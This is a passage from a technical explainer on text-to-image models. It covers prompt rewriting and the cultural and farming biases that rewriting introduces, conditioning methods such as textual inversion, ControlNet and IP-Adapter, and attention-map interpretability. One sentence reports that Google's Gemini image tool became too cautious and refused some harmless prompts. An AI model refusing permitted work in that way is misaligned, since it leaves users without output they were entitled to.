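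The published instructions tell GPT-4 to turn short prompts into "extremely detailed and descriptive" ones of 15 to 80 words. In an included sample, "a man holding a sword" becomes a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, holding a blade that glows blue. These added details are consistent with the request, but the user didn't choose them.

Betker and colleagues tested prompt expansion on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts. A vision-language model compared each picture with the original short prompt, so the added details earned no credit. Expansion raised DALL-E 3's score from 70.4% to 81.0%. DALL-E 2 gained only 3.4 percentage points and SDXL 4.2. The larger gain for DALL-E 3 fits the explanation about training captions, though DALL-E 3 may simply be better at using detail. The vision-language model did no better than chance at judging some kinds of prompt, including those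 about counting.

Rewriting also helped OpenAI enforce its rules. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT removed the names of public figures from prompts and replaced branded objects with generic ones. In an early trial, the people in the pictures had been mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to add specific, more varied attributes to people when the user hadn't specified them. A second rewriting pass would have come closer to OpenAI's goals, raising an internal score from 64.0 to at least 75.3, but OpenAI launched without it, citing delay among other reasons.

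According to the same document, rewriting can change what a prompt means. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human.

### Who can see or disable it

Developers' access to the rewritten prompt depends on which OpenAI interface they use. The Responses API, which lets developers' programs generate images within a conversation, rewrites prompts automatically and returns the new text with the picture. The guide describes no way to turn this off. The simpler Image API takes a single prompt and returns an image. OpenAI's *Images*, the reference page for that interface, specifies that current GPT Image models don't return a revised prompt there, but not whether they still use one.

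Google gives developers more control by letting them disable rewriting, which is on by default for Imagen 4, though it warns that doing so may reduce image quality (Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*). Google returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words, so developers with longer prompts can't check what the rewriter changed. The seed also stops working while rewriting is on, according to *Imagen API*, which appears to be a copy of Google's reference documentation. The rewriter may produce a different prompt each time, so the same starting noise no longer guarantees the same picture. Venice, a smaller company, leaves rewriting off unless the developer requests it (Venice's *Prompt Enhancement*).

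*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies show the rewritten prompt through developer interfaces but not to ordinary users on their websites. Developers lost access to xAI's rewritten prompts around March 2026, when its system began returning an empty text in their place.

### The farm study

DALL-E 3 had no setting to turn off prompt rewriting, but users could often prevent it by adding an instruction to the prompt. Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025), in *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, used this method to compare images made with and without rewriting. They submitted 48 prompts about dairy and pig farms 100 times each, producing 4,800 images. Half of the prompts included an instruction to add no detail and use the prompt as written.

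With rewriting, the prompt "A dairy farm." produced cows on pasture in 100% of images. When the instruction inhibited rewriting, 60% of images showed cows indoors (95% confidence interval: 50% to 70%). For pig farms, 99% of images showed outdoor scenes with rewriting, while 96% of those made without it showed pigs indoors, behind metal railings on concrete floors. The rewriting step fairly clearly introduced the outdoor scenes. One rewritten prompt described "a vast field of lush, green grass".

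Asking for a "typical" farm made no difference while rewriting was on. Even a request for an accurate picture of what most dairy farms look like gave pasture in 94% of images. For these requests, the instruction not to rewrite failed to stop the rewriting and only made the additions simpler, and the pasture share fell to 77%. A typed instruction is therefore an unreliable way to turn off rewriting. However, Sheng and colleagues could check the returned text to see whether the instruction had worked, and for the plain prompts it had in at least 99% of cases.

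Farmers in industrialised countries keep most of these animals indoors, so the images without rewriting usually looked more realistic. New Zealand is the exception. The table shows the share of dairy images with pasture when the instruction inhibited rewriting. With rewriting, the share was 90% to 100% for all three countries.

| Country | "A dairy farm in …" | "A typical dairy farm in …" | Actual access to pasture |
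|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 10% | under 3% of lactating cows |
| Germany | 6% | 15% | no current figure; an older projection gave 5% for 2025 |
| New Zealand | 29% | 57% | 99% |

With rewriting, the share of cows shown in barns was almost the same for every country, which was badly wrong for the United States and about right for New Zealand. Sheng and colleagues take the images made without rewriting as a sign that the underlying model reflects how farms really operate. Those images did rank the three countries correctly, but with the plain prompt they also showed most New Zealand cows in barns. Part of the model's apparent realism may therefore be a general tendency to draw barns, which happens to match American farms.

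Nobody can now repeat the experiment on the same system, because OpenAI retired DALL-E 3 in May 2026.

### Cultural stereotypes in rewritten prompts

Urman and colleagues looked for similar behavior in newer systems. Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, uses 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room". Each subject appears in one English prompt that names no country and in 31 prompts that name a country and are written in a language used there, for a total of 8,960 prompts. They collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026.

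They computed two scores from the text. The markedness score measures how much naming a country changes the rewritten prompt:

markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁)

Here the vector e₀ represents the meaning of the rewritten prompt without the country, and e₁ represents its meaning with the country. The score is 0 if the two texts have the same meaning. The United States had the lowest scores, from 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, followed by the United Kingdom. Finnish prompts about Finland reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3.

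A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Finland should look different from one with no stated location. The comparison also favours English-speaking countries, because their prompts were in the same language as the baseline, and translation alone may change how a system rewrites a prompt.

The flattening score measures whether the rewriter keeps adding the same few national words, whatever the subject:

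flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive for the country. Spread is the share of the country's prompts that received at least one of its ten most distinctive words. If 20% of the added vocabulary is distinctive and 90% of prompts contain a top-ten word, the score is 0.55. Swedish-language prompts about Finland reached 0.55 in GPT Image 1.5, and prompts about Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every system. Words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in prompts on nearly any topic.

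Neither score distinguishes a stereotype from a harmless regional detail, so Urman and colleagues also read the most distinctive words in the rewritten prompts. These included pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, and sombreros and mariachi bands for Mexico. For "a lawyer in Finland", the rewriter for GPT Image 1.5 added snow-dusted buildings. DALL-E 3 changed "an opposition politician in Australia" to a politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground.

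The audit covers only requests that the systems accepted. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China, compared with less than 17% of those about English-speaking countries.

### Does the rewriting cause the stereotypes?

Even when rewritten prompts contain stereotypes, the stereotypes in the pictures may come from the image model itself. For example, a model that learned about Finland from holiday photographs might draw snow whatever the rewriter wrote. To separate the two explanations, Urman and colleagues gave original prompts and the versions rewritten for GPT Image 1.5 to two open models with no rewriting step, FLUX.2 [dev] and SDXL Lightning, a fast version of SDXL. A vision-language model then described every picture.

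The same image model generated both images in each pair with the same settings, so any bias in its weights could affect both. Because only the prompt changed, a consistent difference across many pairs must come from the rewriting.

Rewriting the prompts clearly changed the pictures. In descriptions of FLUX.2 [dev]'s pictures of British subjects, the word "jack", as in Union Jack, appeared 11.7% of the time with the original prompts and 39.8% with the rewritten ones. For SDXL Lightning, it rose from 1.8% to 17.9%. Deserts appeared in none of FLUX.2 [dev]'s Australian pictures before rewriting and in 14.3% after. India was a partial exception, because both image models already included markers such as bindis and dhotis with the original prompts, though rewriting added others, such as marigolds.

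The flattening scores for the pictures also rose, but the sizes of these increases are unreliable because several scores are above 1, and an average of two shares can't exceed 1. The word counts don't depend on that formula.

The main test covers only the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, all with English prompts, so that differences between languages couldn't affect the result. In a smaller test on Switzerland, rewriting added items such as fondue and lederhosen beyond what changing the language did. For Finland, Egypt and the other countries, the evidence linking text to picture is only correlational.

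All the rewritten prompts in the test also came from one small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, which Urman and colleagues chose themselves. OpenAI's own image model might respond to these prompts differently from FLUX.2 [dev]. The test had no control in which a rewriter added as much detail without national symbols. It therefore shows that these rewritten prompts caused stereotypes, but not whether longer prompts inevitably do. If the stereotypes come from how this rewriter chooses details, a company could reduce them by changing the rewriter's instructions, without retraining the image model.

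### The Gemini suspension

Google's attempt to increase variety failed publicly in February 2024. The company suspended pictures of people in its Gemini assistant about three weeks after adding image generation. DailyAI's *Google pulls Gemini’s image generator feature after controversial results* (2024) reported that users had received racially diverse pictures of the US Founding Fathers and of Nazi-era German soldiers.

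Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

Raghavan didn't explain how the tuning worked or mention prompt rewriting. CXOToday's *Google Pauses Images on Gemini* blamed "hardcoding under the hood", which is a guess about the mechanism. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke", which is a claim about the company's motives rather than its software.

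Rewriting is a plausible cause of Google's error, since OpenAI had already documented a rewriter that varied the descriptions of people whom users had left unspecified. If such a rewriter ignores historical context, it will also vary the description of "a German soldier in 1943". But Google could have produced the same error by training the image model towards variety. If the text that reached the image model specified ethnicities that users hadn't requested, a rewriter was at least partly responsible.

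### Models that plan before drawing

Some newer systems do more than rewrite the prompt. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) reported that OpenAI called Images 2.0, which has a thinking mode, its "first image model with thinking capabilities". The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* compares it with Google's Nano Banana Pro, which also reasons before generating an image, and adds that Images 2.0 can make up to eight consistent images from one prompt.

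A rewritten prompt is fairly easy to study because it is a single text that a researcher can read, edit or give to another image model, as Urman and colleagues did. Planning may involve search results and layout decisions that never appear in a revised prompt. Live search also makes experiments harder to repeat, because the same request may return different information the next day.

The "complexity" setting of GPT Image 2.6 sets the level of planning to low, medium or high, with high as the default. OpenAI's guide describes no level that turns planning off. It recommends higher levels for dense text and complicated layouts, but warns that they can introduce unwanted changes. OpenAI's reference page lists a field for the number of text tokens the model generated, but no field for the text of a plan.

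A developer can compare many pictures at low and high complexity and measure the average difference. But if a sign repeatedly appears on the left of the scene at low complexity and on the right at high complexity, the developer can't tell whether the plan specified the new position or the drawing stage failed to follow the plan.

Publishing the plan would help, but a readable plan might omit whatever determined the picture. Testing this would require changing one item in the plan, such as the position of a sign, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the picture changes to match. OpenAI's documented interfaces don't allow this.

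## Learned tokens, spatial maps and reference images as inputs

A prompt can't fully describe a particular painted teapot or fix the exact position of its handle, so users can also give an image model a learned token, a map of the layout, a reference image or a chosen starting noise. Some of these inputs work only after someone has trained extra weights, or the whole model, to use them.

### Learning a new word

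Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced textual inversion, which adds an invented word to a model's vocabulary. A text encoder begins by looking up a vector for each token in a table, and then combines these vectors into the text embedding. Textual inversion adds a row to the table for a placeholder, S\*, and searches for the vector v that best lets the model reproduce three to five example images:

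v\* = argmin over v of E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c(y, v))‖²

Here y is a neutral caption such as "A photo of S\*", and c(y, v) is its text embedding when S\* has the vector v. E is the average over example images, captions, noise and noise levels. The model's original training minimized the same error, but here the text encoder and the denoising network stay frozen and only v changes. Gal and colleagues started from the vector of an ordinary word, such as "cat", and optimized it for 5,000 steps on an early latent diffusion model with 1.4 billion parameters, which took about two hours. The user can then use S\* in a prompt such as "an oil painting of S\*".

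Gal and colleagues measured likeness by using CLIP to compare 64 generated images with the examples. They also measured how well images matched new prompts, such as "A photo of S\* on the moon". The generated images resembled the examples about as closely as the examples resembled each other. However, CLIP is not very sensitive to exact shape, and the method often gets precise shapes wrong. People's descriptions of the same objects, some as long as 30 words, did worse on both measures. Learning two or three vectors per object didn't improve the likeness and made the object harder to place in new scenes.

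Learned tokens can also weaken the effect of the rest of the prompt. A request for a particular dog in a Santa hat may produce the dog without the hat. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) traced this to the length of the learned vectors, often above 20, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary words. Each layer of the text encoder adds an update of limited size to a token's vector. An update of length 1 at right angles to the vector turns a vector of length 0.4 by 68°, but one of length 20 by only 3°, so the surrounding words barely affect the learned token. Information about the token's position in the sentence is also lost. A small classifier that could identify the position of every ordinary token failed almost completely on the learned ones.

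Kim and colleagues therefore fixed the length at the vocabulary's average and learned only the direction. On SDXL, the score for matching the prompt rose from 0.292 to 0.522, while similarity to the subject fell from 0.561 to 0.450. On two sizes of SANA 1.5, a newer diffusion transformer, the prompt score rose by more than 0.1 and similarity hardly changed. Training took about 7 minutes per subject on SDXL.

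Textual inversion is now mainly a method for older models. *Decoupled Guidance* (2026) uses it as a baseline on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and uses Kim and colleagues' version as the baseline on SDXL. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, it uses a LoRA adapter instead.

### Maps of the layout

Words are also a poor way to specify a layout. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced ControlNet, which makes Stable Diffusion follow a map of the desired picture. The map can show outlines, the distance of each point from the camera, or a person's pose as a stick figure. Zhang and colleagues froze the original model, copied the shrinking half of its U-Net and the bottleneck, and trained the copy to use the map. For a single block, the calculation is

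y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(m); Θ′))

F(x; Θ) is the frozen block's output for the input x. Θ′ are the copy's weights, which start equal to Θ. m is the map after a small encoder shrinks it to the size of the latent. Z₁ and Z₂ are connecting layers whose weights all start at zero. In the complete network, the copy's outputs enter the frozen model at the bottleneck and through the skip connections.

Because Z₂ starts at zero, the combined model initially behaves exactly like Stable Diffusion. Random starting weights would feed noise into a working network, and training would damage the copied weights as it compensated for that noise. A weight that starts at zero can still be trained. If a connection computes w × a, with w = 0 and a = 3, its output is zero, but raising w to 0.01 would raise the output to 0.03. Training can therefore determine which way to move w, and once w is no longer zero,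 the copy begins to learn too. When Zhang and colleagues used random starting weights, performance fell to about the level of ControlNet-lite, a much smaller version with a single layer in place of each copied block.

To measure accuracy, Zhang and colleagues generated pictures from maps that label each region as sky, building and so on, then ran a segmentation model on the pictures to recover the regions. The score is the area where the requested and recovered regions overlap, divided by the area they cover together. ControlNet scored 0.35 and ControlNet-lite 0.32. The segmentation model scored only 0.58 on the real photographs, so a perfect generator would probably not score much higher. Twelve people who ranked pictures made from sketches also put ControlNet first for fidelity, at 4.28 out of 5 against 4.09 for ControlNet-lite. Copying the pretrained blocks therefore improved these two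 measures only a little. The difference was larger when the prompt was empty or vague, and ControlNet-lite often failed to recognise what the map showed.

Training a ControlNet takes little data and compute by the standards of image models. One for depth maps took 200,000 images and five days on a single consumer graphics card. Stability AI trained its own depth model on more than 12 million images, yet people who had practised telling the two models' images apart were right only 52% of the time.

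*OmniControlNet* (2024) points out that each kind of map needs its own ControlNet. Researchers still use the method for specialised tasks, such as generating synthetic thermal images in *Text2Thermal* (2026). Some general editing models no longer need the extra network. According to Alibaba's Qwen team, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 takes depth, edge and pose maps as ordinary input images.

### Reference images through an adapter

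Textual inversion needs a new round of training for every object. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, trained an add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.5 once, after which it accepts any reference image. A frozen CLIP image encoder summarises the reference as one vector, and a small trained layer turns this into four vectors that play the role of extra words. Each of the model's 16 cross-attention layers then gets a second attention operation for them:

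output = Attention(Q, K, V) + λ · Attention(Q, K′, V′)

The first term is the original attention to the text. The second term uses the same queries, but its K′ and V′ are computed from the reference image with new weight matrices. The user sets λ, and at λ = 0 the model works as it did without the adapter. Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler design that fed the image vectors into the existing text attention. Its pictures were worse and resembled the reference less, probably because the existing key and value matrices had learned to process only text.

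Ye and colleagues trained the adapter's 22 million weights on about 10 million image-caption pairs. On 5,000 reference photographs, the CLIP similarity between reference and output was 0.828, compared with 0.736 for the best competing adapter and 0.810 for a version of Stable Diffusion with 870 million retrained weights. These scores probably overstate the adapter's performance, because a CLIP score is likely to miss the same details that a CLIP encoder discards. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the output resembles the reference in content and style but doesn't reliably show the same individual subject. A variant using 16 vectors that carry more detail came closer but also tended to copy the reference's layout.

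IP-Adapter was still in research use in 2025, when *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (2025) combined it with a ControlNet for depth.

### Reference images as context

Diffusion transformers allow a more direct approach because they already process text and image tokens in one sequence, so a reference image can be added as more tokens. *OminiControl* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with FLUX.1. The model's own image encoder converts the reference into tokens, and a trained LoRA adapter enables the existing blocks to use them. The adapter adds about 0.1% to the model's parameters, compared with 27.5% for a ControlNet and 7.6% for an IP-Adapter on FLUX.1.

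The method handles both maps and subjects by assigning different positions to the reference tokens. An edge map gets the same grid positions as the output, so each edge lines up with the region it describes. A photograph of a toy gets shifted positions, so the toy can appear anywhere. In place of IP-Adapter's λ, Tan and colleagues add log γ to the attention scores between the output and the reference. Since softmax exponentiates the scores, this multiplies the reference's weights by γ before they are rescaled to add up to 1. They measure control by extracting edges or depth from the output and comparing them with the input map.

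Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, retrained the image model itself. Starting from a FLUX.1 checkpoint, they used millions of examples that each combined a reference image, an instruction and a target image. At every denoising step, the output tokens change while the reference tokens stay clean. Their benchmark has 1,026 image-instruction pairs, 193 of which ask for the same character in a new scene. People compared the results, and a face recognition model measured how much faces had changed. Kontext preserved faces best among the models tested, but OpenAI's gpt-image-1 was better at edits to the whole picture. Batifol and colleagues work for Black Forest Labs, which sells Kontext.

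This approach has since become common. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a single model for both generation and editing. FLUX.2 [dev] also does both, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 2 with a new multi-reference feature*. Some systems pass each reference image through two encoders. *WeAgent-MMGenEdit* (2026) uses one frozen encoder for visual detail and a frozen vision-language encoder for meaning.

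Attention compares every token with every other, so reference images add a lot of computation. For a 512 × 512 image, one reference of the same size raises FLUX.1's token count from 1,536 to 2,560 and multiplies the number of comparisons by 2.8. Ten references multiply it by 59. *ToDoPro* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by discarding tokens early. *VIBE* (2026) keeps the number of tokens the same by stacking the reference on the noisy latent as extra channels, although Batifol and colleagues had found that this design worked less well in early tests.

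Products limit the number of reference images. Raymond (2025) reports in *画像生成AIの新王者決定戦。グーグルNano Banana Proに挑むFLUX.2の衝撃* that Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14. Black Forest Labs' *What is multi-reference editing?* recommends no more than six for FLUX.2 [dev], and Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 works best with one to three. Users of closed models can also control images this way because it requires only an upload. OpenAI also lets users mark where on an image they want a change, and Mediasat reports that Images 2.6 extended this feature from ChatGPT to developers.

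### Choosing the starting noise

The starting noise is also an input, and some seeds suit some prompts better than others. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 480 images with each of five seeds, from prompts for four objects. A vision-language model counted the objects. The best seed produced the right number in 41.0% of images and the worst in 28.3%, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.00012). With other kinds of object, the best seed was right in 38.3% of images and the worst in 17.5%.

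The cause seems to be layout. A given seed tends to put objects in the same areas, whatever the objects are. Some arrangements, such as a two-by-two grid, leave room for four separate objects, while others crowd them together and some objects go missing.

Li and colleagues then tested 100 seeds and kept the best three for each number. On new prompts, overall counting accuracy rose from 37.5% to 43.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from requests for three objects (43.3% to 62.5%) and four (29.2% to 39.2%), while accuracy for two and five fell slightly. Using only three seeds also makes the pictures less varied. This method requires no training or access to weights, only a product that lets users set the seed. Each model probably needs its own list of good seeds.

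Noise optimisation searches for a good starting noise instead of picking one from a list:

z\* = argmax over z of r(G(z, c), c)

G is the frozen image model, z the starting noise and c the prompt. The reward r is an automatic score, such as how well the picture matches the prompt. *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) uses rewards for object counts and legible text on two fast models, SDXL-Turbo and DMD2. Its search tries variations in batches of 16 and needs only their scores, not gradients. But the user must be able to supply the noise itself, which a seed setting doesn't allow.

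Searching for suitable noise again for every image is slow. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) instead trains a separate network once to adjust the noise, and leaves the image model frozen. *Noise Projection* (2025) trains a similar network that takes the prompt into account and should barely change noise that already suits the prompt.

The search can also exploit errors in the reward. *MIRA* (2025) describes high-scoring pictures with harsh contrast, oversaturated colours or an unnatural look. Keeping the new noise close to the original doesn't reliably prevent this, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. *MIRA* instead penalises changes in the distribution of images. A high reward after optimisation is weak evidence of a better picture unless people or a different scorer also rate it higher.

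### Where an input ends and a model change begins

All of these controls look like inputs to the user, but they differ greatly in how much of the model someone had to train.

| Control | Trained part | Frozen part | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed selection | none | everything | a seed setting |
| Noise optimisation | the noise, or a network that adjusts it | the image model | control of the noise; gradients for some methods |
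| Textual inversion | one vector (768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5) | all weights | gradients through open weights |
| IP-Adapter | 22 million new weights | the original model and the CLIP encoder | open weights and the adapter |
| ControlNet | about 361 million new weights | the original model | open weights and a ControlNet for that kind of map |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | the image network, retrained by its maker | the image encoder | an upload |

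The U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 860 million weights, and a ControlNet adds roughly 42% more. Removing the ControlNet restores the original model exactly, as does setting λ to 0 in IP-Adapter. By this measure, uploading a photograph to Kontext depends on the largest change to the model, because Kontext's training changed the weights used to generate every image and can't be switched off in this way.

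Leaving a model's weights unchanged doesn't necessarily make a control easier to understand. Kim and colleagues found that when ordinary textual inversion learned a vector for a cat, the vector pointed away from those for "cat" and "kitten", so nobody could read it as a word even though it entered the model like one.

Users normally load LoRA adapters themselves, but a model update can build them in. The Decoder's *Qwen updates image editing model with better character consistency* reports that Qwen built popular community-made adapters into Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, so users can get their effects with a prompt alone.

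## Locating a concept with attention maps and causal tests

Changing a concept inside an open model is easier if you know which part of the image a word affects and which layers carry the word's information. Researchers started with cross-attention because its weights link each word of the prompt to each region of the image.

### Heat maps from cross-attention

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, introduced DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), which combines the attention weights into one heat map per word. In the earlier example, a region in the upper half of the picture gave "cube" a weight of 67%. That weight came from one attention head in one layer at one denoising step. Stable Diffusion 2.0, the model in this study, produces thousands of small maps for every word, and the maps from deeper layers are coarser because the U-Net shrinks the latent. DAAM enlarges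 them all to the size of the image and adds them up:

Dₖ(x, y) = Σₜ Σᵢ Σₕ Ãₜᵢₕₖ(x, y)

Here k is the word, (x, y) is a pixel, and Ã is the enlarged attention weight at step t, layer i and head h. To turn the heat map into an outline, DAAM keeps every pixel whose total is at least a fraction τ of the highest total. If the highest total is 50 and τ is 0.4, the outline includes every pixel with a total of 20 or more.

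Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from ordinary photo captions and 100 from captions with randomly swapped nouns, then outlined the objects by hand. They scored DAAM's outlines against the hand-drawn ones with the overlap measure from the ControlNet test, where 100% is a perfect match. With τ = 0.4, DAAM scored 60.7% for the ordinary captions and 58.3% for the swapped ones. Marking the whole image as the object would score about 20%. CLIPSeg, a model trained on human outlines, scored 71.6% and 70.9%. DAAM therefore finds objects fairly well, even though Stable Diffusion wasn't trained to outline them.

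Verbs and adjectives have no clear outline in an image, so 50 people rated how well the heat maps reflected the words. The typical rating was close to "good" for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and closer to "fair" for numerals and adverbs. These ratings show only that the maps are plausible. As Tang and colleagues concede, a map for "quickly" could also seem right for "running".

The two words' heat maps also tend to overlap more in failed images. Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts that each named two objects, some of the same kind ("a giraffe and a zebra") and some of different kinds ("a cake and a bus"). Both objects appeared in 52% of images for similar pairs and 61% for dissimilar ones. The heat maps overlapped by 46.7% for similar pairs and 22.9% for dissimilar ones. When the overlap was low, more than 70% of images were correct, compared with at most 36% when it was high. But the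 overlap could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. If the model draws only one animal, both words' maps may highlight it because the other animal is missing from the image.

DAAM gives every attention head equal weight, although heads may have different functions. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) scored each head's relevance to human-specified visual concepts. They tested the scores by weakening heads in order of relevance and observing how the images changed. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses these scores to choose which heads to include in a heat map.

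### Heat maps from diffusion transformers

DAAM doesn't transfer well to FLUX.1, where the vector for each word changes from block to block. Attention maps also exist only for words in the prompt, and adding a word to get its map would change the picture.

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, avoided this problem by adding extra tokens that can't affect the image. The user lists some concepts, such as "cat", "grass" and "sky", and the text encoder gives each one a starting vector. In every double-stream block, the concept tokens pass through the weights that normally process the prompt. They draw information from the image patches and from each other, but the image patches and the prompt ignore them. The method then compares the attention outputs, which are the vectors that each token receives from the attention operation:

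map = softmax(O Pᵀ)

Each row of O is the output for an image patch, and each row of P is the output for a concept. For every patch, the softmax runs across the concepts. The final map averages the results from ten of the later double-stream blocks.

Helbling and colleagues tested this on photographs with human annotations. They encoded each photo, added a medium amount of noise and ran it through FLUX.1 [schnell]. The table shows the same overlap score as before, as a percentage. ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276 photos, most with one central object, and Pascal VOC is another collection of annotated photos.

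| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one kind of object | Pascal VOC, all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention, FLUX.1 [schnell] | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Plain attention weights, FLUX.1 [schnell] | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM, SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | – |
| DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |

DINO, an image model whose attention maps don't depend on any word, nearly matches ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation, so a method can score well there just by finding the main object. The last column is a better test of whether a map is specific to a particular word, because each patch has to be matched to the right concept among several, and ConceptAttention's lead is much larger there. DAAM's scores in the table aren't directly comparable with the 60.7% above, which came from images the model had generated itself.

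Much of the gain comes from using attention outputs instead of attention weights. Letting the concepts attend to each other also raised the ImageNet score from 62.0% to 71.0%. Helbling and colleagues suggest that this makes the concepts more distinct, so that "grass" and "background" don't match the same patches.

A ConceptAttention map is evidence about what a patch represents, but it can't show what caused the patch to look that way, because the concept tokens don't influence the image. A map for "sky" can be accurate even if the prompt never mentions the sky.

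### Using the maps as controls

Other methods change the attention weights during generation. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, used them to edit a picture without losing its layout. Normally, changing "lemon cake" to another kind of cake produces a differently shaped cake, even with the same seed. Prompt-to-Prompt runs the old and new prompts side by side from the same noise. At each step it computes the attention weights M for the old prompt and the values V for the new one, and combines them:

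output = M(old) V(new)

The regions that drew on "lemon" now draw on the new word, so the ingredients change but the shape stays the same. Hertz and colleagues demonstrated this with Google's Imagen. When the new prompt adds a phrase, as in "children drawing of a castle next to a river", the method reuses the old weights only for the words the two prompts share.

Reusing the old weights at every step can constrain the picture too much. When "bicycle" was changed to "car" this way, the model still drew a bicycle, so the attention weights alone were enough to impose its shape even without the word in the prompt. Hertz and colleagues therefore reused the weights only in the early steps, which fix most of the composition, and let the new prompt determine the rest.

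The user can also strengthen or weaken a word by multiplying its attention weights by a number from −2 to 2. In the earlier example, doubling the weight of "red" raises it from 24% to 48% without changing the other words' weights, so the total becomes 124%, whereas writing "red" twice in the prompt takes weight from the other words. A negative multiplier subtracts the word's contribution.

Attend-and-Excite, which Hila Chefer and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to prevent Stable Diffusion from leaving out an object. Given "a cat and a frog", the model may draw only the cat. During generation, the method finds the highest attention weight that each subject word receives anywhere in the image, and computes a loss from the most neglected word:

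L = maxₛ (1 − maxᵢ Aᵢₛ)

Here Aᵢₛ is the weight that region i gives to subject word s. If the highest weight is 0.8 for "cat" and 0.3 for "frog", the loss is 0.7, determined by "frog". The method then changes the latent slightly to reduce the loss, so that some region gives "frog" more weight, and continues denoising. The model's parameters stay the same. According to Helbling and colleagues, interventions of this kind can also help assign attributes to the right objects. Park and colleagues reduced the same neglect of objects by adjusting individual attention heads.

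### What a heat map leaves out

Prompt-to-Prompt gives causal evidence because it changes the attention weights and the picture changes as a result. A heat map only records the weights. A high weight on "cube" in the region around a cube doesn't show what information that region received from the word. The text encoder has already mixed information between the words, so the vector at "cube" may be what makes the cube red. A heat map for "red" could then be faint even though the word "red" is responsible for the colour.

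Attention weights also leave out what the value vectors carry. Suppose a region gives one word a weight of 0.6 and another 0.2, but their value vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 4. The first word contributes a vector of length 0.3 and the second one of length 0.8, yet a heat map would rank the first word higher. Contributions from different heads can also cancel out, which a heat map can't show because attention weights are never negative. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise distinguishes the attention map, which relates words to regions, from the value, which holds the semantic content. In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues examined the matrices that produce and transform the values, and found that each concept occupies only a few directions in them.

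An experiment by Tang and colleagues shows how much the values can matter. They generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" while keeping all the attention maps fixed. The shed changed along with the shovel, becoming grey or wooden. Text enters Stable Diffusion only through cross-attention, so with the maps fixed, the difference must have come through the values. The experiment used only a handful of prompts, but heat maps could not have distinguished the three pictures.

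A researcher can test whether a word matters by removing it from the prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) deleted one word at a time from Stable Diffusion prompts while keeping the seed fixed. For each attention head, they compared the distribution of contributions across words before and after the deletion. The difference gives the head's "spike score", which is high if the head reacted strongly to the missing word. They report systematic patterns, including specialised heads and changes in meaning over the denoising steps.

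Deleting a word from the prompt is a causal test, because any difference in the picture is an effect of the deletion. The spike scores are weaker evidence of a head's role, because a head's activity can change without affecting the picture. Deleting a word also shifts the position of every word after it, which may change the activity of many heads for reasons unrelated to meaning. Testing a head's role requires changing that head. *Patch Explorer* (2025) lets users do this interactively in individual layers and steps, for example to add a unicorn's horn to a horse.

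### Causal tracing

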